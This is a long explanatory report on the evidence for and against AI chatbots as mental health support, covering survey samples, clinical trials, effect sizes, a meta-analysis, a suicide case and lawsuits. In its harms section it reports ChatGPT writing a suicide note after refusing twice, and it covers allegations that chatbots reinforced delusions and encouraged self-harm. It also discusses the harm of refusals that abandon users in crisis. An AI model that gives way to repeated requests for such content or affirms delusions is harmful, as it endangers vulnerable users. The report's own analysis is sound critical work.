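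Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries. People who join online survey panels already spend time online, so these samples are poorly suited to studying what people do online. In the other two countries, Kenya and South Africa, interviewers surveyed nationally representative samples face to face. This difference in method makes those two countries harder to compare with the rest, because a young person may be less willing to tell an interviewer about an AI friend than to tick a box on a screen.

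### Whom the studies leave out

Trials of chatbots often recruit university students. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes one of the larger ones, which randomised 995 distressed university students aged 18 to 35. A Swiss feasibility study, *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, also concerns students. Students are an understandable choice because they are easy for academics to reach, comfortable with the technology and often distressed. But they can also read well, usually have some access to counselling, and are more likely than most people to notice when a chatbot gives a bad answer. Their results may not hold for a 50-year-old who has lost his job, or for a 14-year-old.

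**Low- and middle-income countries.** The commission calls itself global, but global surveys can include very few people from each country. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that consults the public about AI, surveyed about 1,058 people across 70 countries and found that 42.8% used AI at least weekly for emotional support or personal issues. That averages 15 people per country, which is enough to show that the habit is international but too few to compare Kenya with India.

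Studies within a single country often have a different limit. In *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, Chavez Sosa and Huancahuire-Vega (2026) surveyed 187 medical students at one Peruvian university, measuring their dependence on AI, stress, anxiety and depression once, in 2025. They were concerned about students' increasing reliance on AI for study and decisions. This is a reasonable subject, but it leaves open whether a Peruvian with depression and no doctor would benefit from talking to a chatbot. PATH's Kenyan trial does not answer that question either, since its patients never used the AI themselves.

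Conditions of use also differ. A person who shares a phone with relatives has less privacy than an American student, and someone who pays for data by the megabyte may use a free product with a weaker model. A crisis message that lists an American helpline does not help someone in Lima. Researchers cannot account for these differences by adjusting an American average, so they have to run studies where the people live.

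**Languages other than English.** Language models are trained on much more text in English than in Shona or Quechua. A model may therefore be fluent in a language and still miss how its speakers talk about distress. Shona speakers commonly use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for what a psychiatrist might call depression or anxiety. A chatbot that took the phrase literally might suggest a break from work. People also mix languages within a sentence, use slang, or hint at suicide without naming it. Test messages translated from English don't capture any of this, because they keep the English way of describing the problem.

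**Children.** Many surveys now cover children, but they record only use and opinion. Of the pupils in the Oxford study who rated the support they got from AI, 55.9% called it helpful, but a child may find a conversation helpful without being any better a month later. Trials with children are harder to run than trials with students because researchers generally need a parent's consent. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents are therefore among the least likely to take part. School surveys also miss children who are absent, sometimes because of poor mental health.

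**People with severe mental illness.** Several surveys include people with a diagnosis. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey of 499 US adults with a past or present mental health condition, 49% of whom had used language models for mental health support, and a Dutch survey of 771 such adults, 38% of whom had used generative AI to talk about psychological complaints. But that description includes both someone who was anxious at university and someone who hears voices today.

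General surveys reach very few people in the second position. If 1% of the population has a psychotic illness, a survey of 2,000 adults will include about 20 such people, or fewer if the illness makes them less likely to respond. If a quarter of those use chatbots, the researchers have five people to study. Trials often exclude anyone who is psychotic or actively suicidal because an untested tool might hurt them, but the same people can still use chatbots outside the trial. Average trial results therefore come from people at lower risk than some of those who will use the product.

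### The treatment gap

The usual explanation for this use is that other help is scarce. The treatment gap is the share of people with a mental health condition who receive no adequate care. The Safespace study cites an estimate that 60% of people with depression worldwide receive no formal treatment. In the US, according to figures Mills Rodrigo cites, 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those went untreated. About 7% of all Americans that age therefore had an untreated major depressive episode that year.

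Because the definition refers to adequate treatment, a person who sees a doctor once and never returns may still belong in the gap, despite having had formal treatment. Waiting lists measure something different. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England risk* (2026) counted 550,610 children and young people on lists for mental health treatment at the end of November 2025. More than half had waited over a year, and 30% over two years. The count includes only those who got a referral, so it leaves out those who never asked for help or whose doctor turned them away.

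Leibowicz and Saltz mention cost, stigma, uneven quality and a shortage of providers as reasons people go without care. A chatbot addresses some of these better than others. A free app that answers at 3am deals with cost and scheduling, and it may help with stigma because no one else has to know. But it cannot prescribe medication, arrange a hospital bed or notice that somebody has stopped eating.

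The gap doesn't explain everything, either. In the Oxford study, 92.1% of the pupils who had used AI for support had also used some other form of support, though 63.2% wanted more. Only 52 of the 24,132 pupils had used AI and nothing else. Adults may be different. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) compared students with a national sample of adults and found that students treated generative AI as a complement to other care, while the adults approached it as a substitute.

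### Is a modest tool better than nothing?

The case for offering people an imperfect chatbot rests on what they would otherwise have. Suppose that therapy lowers a person's score on a depression questionnaire by 5 points, a chatbot lowers it by 2, and going without help leaves it unchanged. Someone with no access to therapy gains 2 points from the chatbot. Someone who uses the chatbot instead of seeing a therapist loses 3. If a share s of the users would otherwise have had therapy, the average gain is

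2(1 − s) − 3s = 2 − 5s

which is positive as long as s is below 40%. If only one user in ten would have seen a therapist, the average gain is 1.5 points. The same tool can therefore be a clear benefit in a district with no psychologist and a clear loss in a city with plenty of them. On this view it would be a mistake to hold a chatbot to the standard of a good therapist whom most of its users will never meet. Leibowicz and Saltz make a related point about refusals: a chatbot that declines to discuss mental health at all may abandon a user in a crisis and miss the chance to direct them to help.

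The argument depends on the unstated assumption that the tool really produces those 2 points. Scarcity makes a small benefit more valuable, but it doesn't make a harmful product helpful. A person with no doctor, and no relative who knows about the conversations, also has nobody to notice when the chatbot gets something badly wrong. A dangerous tool could therefore do the most damage in the same setting where a modestly helpful one could do the most good. People who use the treatment gap to argue for lower safety standards overlook this risk.

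Another objection is that chatbots could reduce the supply of human therapy. BACP, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, argues that no young person should have to turn to a chatbot because nothing else is available, and that the government should fund professional therapy in the health service, schools and community hubs. It accepts that AI "might fill gaps". The fear is that once a cheap product does so, governments and insurers will stop trying to provide the missing therapy, and poorer patients will get software while richer ones see people. In the example above, s would then rise over time, because more users would be people who could have had therapy if the services had survived. At s = 50%, the average effect is a loss of half a point, even though the chatbot is as good as before.

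BACP represents therapists, who stand to lose work to chatbots, and its evidence on quality comes from them. Of nearly 3,000 therapists, 28% said that clients had reported unhelpful therapy guidance from AI. That figure counts therapists who had heard at least one complaint, so it doesn't measure how often the guidance is bad. The argument about budgets doesn't depend on that figure. It is a plausible prediction about politics, given that half a million children are already waiting. But it is a much stronger reason to protect spending on human care than to withhold a tool that works from someone who has no care now.

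Calling the alternative to a chatbot "nothing" is also misleading, because low-cost human help exists. In Zimbabwe, the Friendship Bench programme trains lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, to offer problem-solving therapy on benches outside clinics. A randomised trial published in 2016 found that the programme reduced symptoms of common mental disorders. A health ministry with a small budget should compare a chatbot with a programme like this one, as well as with no care.

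The alternative to a withdrawn purpose-built chatbot may also be a general-purpose assistant. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, a survey prompted by one such withdrawal, notes that researchers still understand little about what the product's users do next.

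## What counts as a benefit, and what trials have found

The argument for offering a modest chatbot to people without care was based on an assumed 2-point reduction in depression score. A few trials have found differences of about that size over three to twelve weeks. But people who say a chatbot helped may mean that they felt better after a conversation, that their symptoms eased, that their life in general improved, or that they reached a person who could treat them. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another.

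### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Improved mood is the easiest benefit to measure. Researchers ask people how good or bad they feel just before and just after a conversation, usually on a sliding scale. No scale has become standard.

Researchers can measure symptoms with standard questionnaires. The PHQ-9 measures how often nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep, have bothered a person in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21.

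Mental wellbeing means how well a person feels and functions, whether or not they have symptoms of a disorder. A common measure is the World Health Organization's WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often a person has felt, for example, cheerful or rested in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 25, and researchers often multiply them by four to get a scale from 0 to 100. A low score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, doesn't guarantee a high WHO-5 score, because someone whose sleep and appetite have recovered may still find little to enjoy.

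Chatbot trials have no standard way to measure whether people reach human care. Researchers could check health records, or ask people months later whether they had seen anyone. Asking whether they intend to seek help is easier, but many people who intend to book an appointment never do.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some used a warm version that behaved like a friend, and others used a cold, formal one. The warm version left people about 2.5 points happier after a conversation, on a 100-point scale, although this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ in mental health, measured by a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing.

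*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports a trial of 995 distressed students in Israel. The trial tested Kai, a chatbot that provides mental health exercises through messaging apps. Anxiety and depression fell more among Kai's users than among students on a waitlist. But Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. They may have needed therapy less, or Kai may have made it easier to put off. The first explanation fits students whose only trouble was mild anxiety better than it fits those with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which Kai did not improve.

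### Effect sizes and the choice of comparison

Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert their results to a common scale. The standardised effect size, often called Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (average in treatment group − average in comparison group) / standard deviation

For symptoms, a negative d favours the treatment, though many papers leave out the minus sign. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

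Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, provide a real example. Over three weeks, PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.47 points more among people who used ChatGPT than among people who only filled in questionnaires. The standard deviation at the start was about 5.6 points, so

d = 2.47 / 5.6 = 0.44

If the scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the ChatGPT group would be doing better than about 67% of the comparison group, against 50% if ChatGPT had no effect. But the same paper cites about 3.3 points as the smallest change on the PHQ-9 that patients would find worthwhile, and 2.47 is less than that. The effect size also depends on who takes part. If the group's scores were more similar, with a standard deviation of 4, the same 2.47 points would give a d of 0.62.

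The comparison group matters even more. Suppose three groups start a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Self-help workbook | 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Waitlist | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

A company could truthfully advertise any of three effect sizes for the chatbot: 1.0 compared with its users' own starting scores, 0.5 compared with the waitlist, or 0.1 compared with the workbook.

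People on a waitlist improve partly because many join a trial when they feel at their worst, and bad periods often pass. They also know they are getting nothing, which may discourage them or lead them to put off finding other help. A workbook gives the comparison group something to do and a reason to expect improvement, so it is a harder test than a waitlist.

Slingshot AI's pilot of its wellness app Ash had no comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The effect sizes by ten weeks looked large, at 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety. But they are before-and-after figures, like the 1.0 in the example, so we cannot tell how much of the average improvement came from Ash. The researchers also classified 57% of participants as non-responders.

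The British company Limbic tested its app, which delivers cognitive-behavioral therapy lessons and exercises in conversation, against a digital workbook with the same content. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomised 540 US adults to one or the other for six weeks. The app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more.

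That result is useful because it undermines the common assumption that a more engaging product must be more effective, and the company deserves credit for publishing it. The paper reports larger improvements in anxiety among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but those people may have been more motivated from the start. The trial also doesn't show that either product works, because it had no waitlist group.

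After 12 weeks, Kai users' anxiety scores had improved by 2.17 points more than those of students in weekly group therapy with psychologists, and by 2.15 points more than those of students on the waitlist. Group therapy therefore did no better than waiting in this trial, which makes Kai's advantage over it much less impressive than an advantage over therapy that works. On depression, Kai users' scores improved by 1.99 points more than those of students on the waitlist, but ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes Kai's results as similar to those of group therapy.

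Kai's users also gained 9.2 points more in wellbeing than the waitlist group and 5.7 more than the therapy group, presumably on the 100-point version of the WHO-5. Dolan writes that the gains were still present three months later, although many students had stopped responding by then. Shoshani, the lead author, is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, and the students rated their own symptoms. An independent trial against individual therapy would be more convincing. The Kai trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, included plans for a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy.

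### The Therabot trial

Therabot, from Jacobson's team at Dartmouth, is the best-known test of generative AI as a treatment. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on it in 2019 and built it on therapist-patient dialogues written in line with CBT.

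*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (NEJM AI, March 2025), reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot. The researchers recruited 210 adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms. Each had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Within each of these groups, the researchers randomly assigned people to Therabot or a waitlist. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

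Symptoms fell more with Therabot than on the waitlist in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. News reports often repeat these percentages, but the comparison with the waitlist is better evidence, because the percentages compare users with their own starting scores and probably include some improvement that would have happened anyway.

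Of the people who had access to Therabot, 95% wrote to it, sending an average of 260 messages over about six hours in total. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

Staff monitored the participants' conversations with Therabot. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, which included medical advice. If half the participants had Therabot, that is 28 interventions for about 105 people. About 100 active users sent some 26,000 messages, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, which is a low error rate. But the trial tested the chatbot together with staff oversight, and nobody knows how the participants would have fared without those 28 interventions.

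The trial has other limits. The waitlist is the easiest comparison to beat, participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and eight weeks is short for conditions that often return. The 210 participants were split across three diagnoses, so each comparison was fairly small. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. New Atlas quotes Heinz as saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

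### What the trials show together

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into a weighted average. It appeared in Frontiers in Public Health on 11 November 2026, the month PATH launched its commission, and pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. Chatbots that delivered CBT reduced depression with an effect size of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, was 0.17 to 0.62. Given the spread of scores in the ChatGPT trial, this effect would be about 2.2 points on the PHQ-9. For anxiety, eight trials with 1,161 participants gave an effect size of 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

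Most of this evidence concerns older technology. Eight of the ten chatbots selected their replies from a stored set, unlike ChatGPT, which readers may have in mind when a 2026 headline mentions "AI chatbots". The two that generated replies account for 331 participants, about a quarter of the total. The Therabot, Limbic and Kai trials are not among the ten, and an updated search in August 2026 added none.

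The average effect of 0.40 may also be too high. When Yuan and colleagues divided the trials by type of chatbot, they found average effects of 0.25 for chatbots with stored replies and 0.27 for those that generate replies. An overall average cannot be larger than the averages of both groups, so they must have weighted the trials differently in the two calculations. The smaller figures fit a method that gives large trials much more influence, which suggests that small trials reported bigger benefits. A statistical test for that pattern was also positive. This may be because small trials with disappointing results were never published in a journal, though ten trials are too few to be sure.

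The largest trial, of 487 adults in Malawi, found an effect on depression of only 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. This result deserves more attention than the average, especially from a commission that calls itself global. The trial is the only one of the ten from a low-income country, where the treatment gap is widest and the argument for a modest tool ought to be strongest. The chatbot used stored replies, and a current language model might or might not do better.

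The average effect on depression was 0.53 in trials that compared chatbots with books and 0.19 in trials that used waitlists. This seems to contradict the rule that products look more effective when compared with a waitlist. But all five comparisons with books were small, with 312 participants between them, and most involved students or other young people. The Malawi trial supplied more than half of the participants in the waitlist comparisons. The country, the users' ages and the chatbot could each explain the reversal, so it is weak evidence about waitlists. To isolate the effect of the comparison group, a trial would need to test one chatbot in one population against both books and a waitlist.

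Yuan and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low. They estimate that the true effect in a new, similar setting could range from a large benefit of 1.09 to a harm of 0.30. A health ministry that bought a CBT chatbot based on the average effect would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

The paper suggests two reasons why the chatbots might help with depression but not anxiety. The first is that there were fewer anxiety trials, which made an effect harder to detect. This explanation is weak, because the confidence interval rules out a benefit larger than about 0.15. The second, better explanation is that only one of the ten chatbots used exposure, a common therapy for anxiety in which a patient gradually faces what they fear. In the Valley News story that VTDigger republished, Heinz imagines a chatbot accompanying patients through such exercises between sessions.

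Kai's result on anxiety shows that the matter isn't settled, and other reviews are also mixed. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies and finds consistent short-term reductions in depression, but improvements in anxiety in only some studies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* finds an effect of 0.41 on stress across six studies of adolescents and young adults.

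### Trials of general-purpose assistants

Few trials have tested the assistants that most people use. The trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to testing whether talking to ChatGPT about one's problems helps, which is the question people usually ask. They assigned 147 English-speaking adults to three groups for three weeks. Sixty were to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. Another 44 used ChatMind, an app that offers structured, solution-focused therapy, and 43 received nothing.

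ChatGPT clearly improved one of four outcomes, depression as measured by the PHQ-9. Scores improved by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, and 2.67 points more with ChatMind, than with nothing. With ChatGPT, anxiety improved by 1.41 points more than in the comparison group and wellbeing by 1.02 points out of 25, but chance could explain both differences. On a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life, the difference was only half a point out of 20.

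Even that result is fragile. The researchers call the study a pilot, and they had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment as one of their main tests. The confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 4.6 points. At least 37% of participants did not complete the final survey, and those in the control group knew they were getting no treatment. Some participants came from a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and on average they had a favourable view of AI therapy.

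Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger trial and found no such benefit. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to imitate a general-purpose assistant, and randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. After a month, those who had discussed emotional matters had worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. On the PHQ-9 scores in Kuta's trial, that would be about a third of a point, too little for anyone to notice.

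A comparison with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once is more informative. A month of emotional conversations left people no better off than one conversation had, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. People who discussed politics improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time from something more useful, without doing direct harm. Their evidence for this is limited because they did not randomise people between the daily and one-off studies.

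The two trials may disagree because they recruited different people. Kirk's participants represented the adult population, and many of them probably had few symptoms to reduce. Kuta's had volunteered for a study of AI therapy, and some had found it through a wellbeing app. Expectations may also explain the difference, since Kuta's control group knew it was going without the AI, while everybody in Kirk's studies talked to an AI at least once. On present evidence, an assistant may reduce depression a little in people who want its help, and probably has no measurable benefit for the average adult.

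Other studies add less evidence of benefit than their size suggests. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites UK research by Luettgau and colleagues with about 6,000 people. Participants acted on AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but the advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* notes that a trial by OpenAI and MIT had no group without ChatGPT. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a group without AI in its study of 1,400 US adults, but mainly examined how AI advice affects people's relationships.

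*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of a US survey to imitate a randomised trial. It compared regular AI users with similar people who did not use AI regularly. The researchers found no evidence that regular use causes depression, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, though they could not exclude large effects in a very small group. Their definition of AI use included work and school, so the finding is limited evidence about people who turn to a chatbot in distress.

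### Why Therabot's results do not carry over to ChatGPT

Therabot reduced depression, but this doesn't show that chatbots in general do. Unlike a general-purpose assistant, Therabot was trained on therapy dialogues and built for one job, and either difference could explain its results. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The same was broadly true of general-purpose assistants at the time.

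These tools also differ from ordinary assistants in how they are supervised. Therabot had staff who corrected it, and EurekAlert! reports that Kai has a human support team on call day and night. Limbic's app puts a separate system between the user and the language model to look for signs of crisis in the user's messages and check the model's replies. An ordinary assistant has whatever safeguards its maker has built in, and usually no clinician sees the conversation.

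The users differ too. Limbic's trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and the students in Kai's trial had mild to moderate distress. People who use an assistant aren't screened this way. Trial participants also followed a schedule, with reminders, for a fixed number of weeks, whereas a person at home may write to an assistant for four hours one night and then not for a month.

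These findings don't prove that assistants work less well, and researchers have to test assistants directly to find out. A current assistant runs on a far more capable model than the one behind Therabot in 2025, and might give better advice. Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatGPT and the therapy app, but their trial was too small to show that the two are equivalent. The true difference on the PHQ-9 could have been anywhere from 2.6 points in the app's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's.

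### The case that these tools help

Supporters of chatbots usually cite access to care first. Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the US has, on average, 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries, receive minimally adequate treatment. Survey respondents in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better* described AI support as immediate, private, free and non-judgemental.

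Trials have tested part of this argument. Those that compare a chatbot with a waitlist estimate how much it helps people who would otherwise go without help, and the results for depression are mostly positive. But the participants were mainly students or people recruited online, many of whom could probably have got help elsewhere. The Malawi trial better matches the situation supporters have in mind, and its result was close to zero.

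A free chatbot is cheaper for its user than a therapist, but a health service needs to know the cost per person who gets better. Dolan lists long-term cost-effectiveness among the questions still open after the Kai trial. Any calculation should include the cost of the staff who monitored Kai and Therabot, because the trial results came from supervised chatbots.

There is better evidence that people are more willing to disclose personal things to a chatbot. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer feared judgement less, and were more willing to express sadness, than people who believed a human was in control. That could matter a great deal to someone who has never told anyone about their depression. But Kirk's trial gives some reason to doubt that disclosing to a chatbot helps people get better. Participants who discussed their emotions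 grew more comfortable sharing personal information than those who discussed politics, but their emotional health was no better.

Privacy is partly a matter of perception. A teenager may value a chatbot because her parents won't see what she tells it, even though a company stores every word. None of the trials described here assigned people to more and less private versions of a chatbot, so they cannot show whether privacy itself improves health or only makes people more likely to start using one.

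Supporters also point to the bond users form with a chatbot. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond used it more and improved more. But people who are already getting better may think more kindly of the tool, so the improvement could have caused the bond. Limbic's trial is a better test of whether use itself helps, because random assignment produced the extra use. The extra use brought no additional relief.

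The hoped-for benefit with the least evidence is that a chatbot can lead people to human care by letting them rehearse what they would say to a doctor. In the Kai trial, the intention to seek therapy fell. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management* describes a study of 214 Indian students in which those who used ChatGPT or a similar tool reported less need for counselling, although their average stress score had fallen only from 16.5 to 15.8. Neither finding shows how many people went on to get human care. Researchers could find out in a trial by asking participants six months later, or by checking their health records with their consent.

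## Sudden and severe harm

Trials of chatbots provide little evidence about suicide or psychosis because they are small and often exclude the people most at risk. Most evidence on these harms comes from chat logs, lawsuits, company estimates, psychiatrists' case reports and tests with simulated users. In public debate, people often conflate three claims that need different evidence.

Checking a claim that a chatbot responded badly requires the full conversation and a standard for judging the response, preferably one that clinicians wrote before they saw the case.

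Another claim is that a chatbot's response contributed to an injury. The conversation may show that a person acted on what the chatbot wrote, but an investigator also needs to know about the person's illnesses, medication and recent losses, and what they told other people. The investigator then has to judge what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently, or if the person had never used it.

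The broadest claim is that chatbots raise the rate of such injuries. Testing it requires comparing the injury rate among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

Any of these can be true without the others. A person may ignore a terrible reply. A chatbot whose replies are all kind may still lead a lonely user to put off confiding in a friend. A product that prevents more deaths than it causes lowers the overall rate, but some families still lose someone because of it.

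### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29 in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. MPR News carried NPR's account in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

Rottenberg left her job as a health policy analyst in Washington in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She moved in with her parents. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist, and her parents took her to doctors about some physical problems. None of them knew she was suicidal, and neither did her therapist or her best friend. The friend found the conversations months after Rottenberg's death.

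Rottenberg mostly asked ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes, help with her CV and names for a puppy. But she had also pasted in a popular prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry. She asked Harry about sleep, psychiatric drugs and doses, and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts.

Central Florida Public Media's *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (2026) describes ChatGPT's advice on anxiety as reasonable and based on evidence. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, it praised her for sharing them, then advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact 988, the US crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, but the third time she asked, it wrote the one she left for her parents.

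Writing the note was clearly a bad response, but the chatbot's omissions, though less obvious, may matter as much. Reiley points out that it never assessed her daughter's suicide risk or challenged her harsh view of herself. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought it should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Reiley also thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came in bullet points.

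Whether the chatbot contributed to her death is much harder to establish. Reiley believes that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that "she might be alive today". This is plausible, since Rottenberg was surrounded by people who wanted to help and was confiding in software that could not call any of them. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of being unwell, so she might have told nobody even without the chatbot.

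A single case like hers cannot show how often such deaths happen. It became public because a friend looked at her laptop and her mother, a writer, decided to speak about it. If ChatGPT persuaded another user to call a friend, journalists are much less likely to have heard about it.

### The lawsuits

Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, but other families have. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company in California over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes her case as adding to "mounting litigation". In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco.

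One of the three is about Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 at 15. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They also say that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them.

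Berg (2026), in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, reports on another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot worsened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. Lawyers for Habib's family can argue that his death has no other obvious explanation, although suicidal people often conceal how they feel. The Californian's lawyers, by contrast, have to separate the chatbot's effects from those of an illness that can cause delusions by itself. But they can argue that a company should expect some of its users to be ill.

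Courts have begun to address these questions of cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, which later combined the suit with a dozen others. His estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case, without deciding whether the allegations are true. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's.

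Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that families have also sued Google, and that both Google and OpenAI deny the claims. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count is relevant but doesn't settle much, because ChatGPT also gave Rottenberg a crisis line number. Google and Character.AI, a companion app company, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits. Settlements may compensate families, but they end a case without a finding on what caused the death.

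To win a lawsuit, a family generally has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that the defect or carelessness more likely than not contributed to the injury. The family doesn't have to prove that chatbots raise the suicide rate, so the outcome of a case doesn't show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

OpenAI has defended its product, and in May 2026 it also added an optional feature called Trusted Contact. Users can name someone for the company to notify in a crisis, if that person agrees. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, trained staff review the situation and may send the contact a short message that includes none of the conversation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that this was a small step in the right direction. She noted that users can switch to an account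 with no contact, and that being turned down by a potential contact may add to a user's distress. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, such as through delusions or hearing voices. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy, often with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amounted to about 1.2 million and 560,000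 people respectively.

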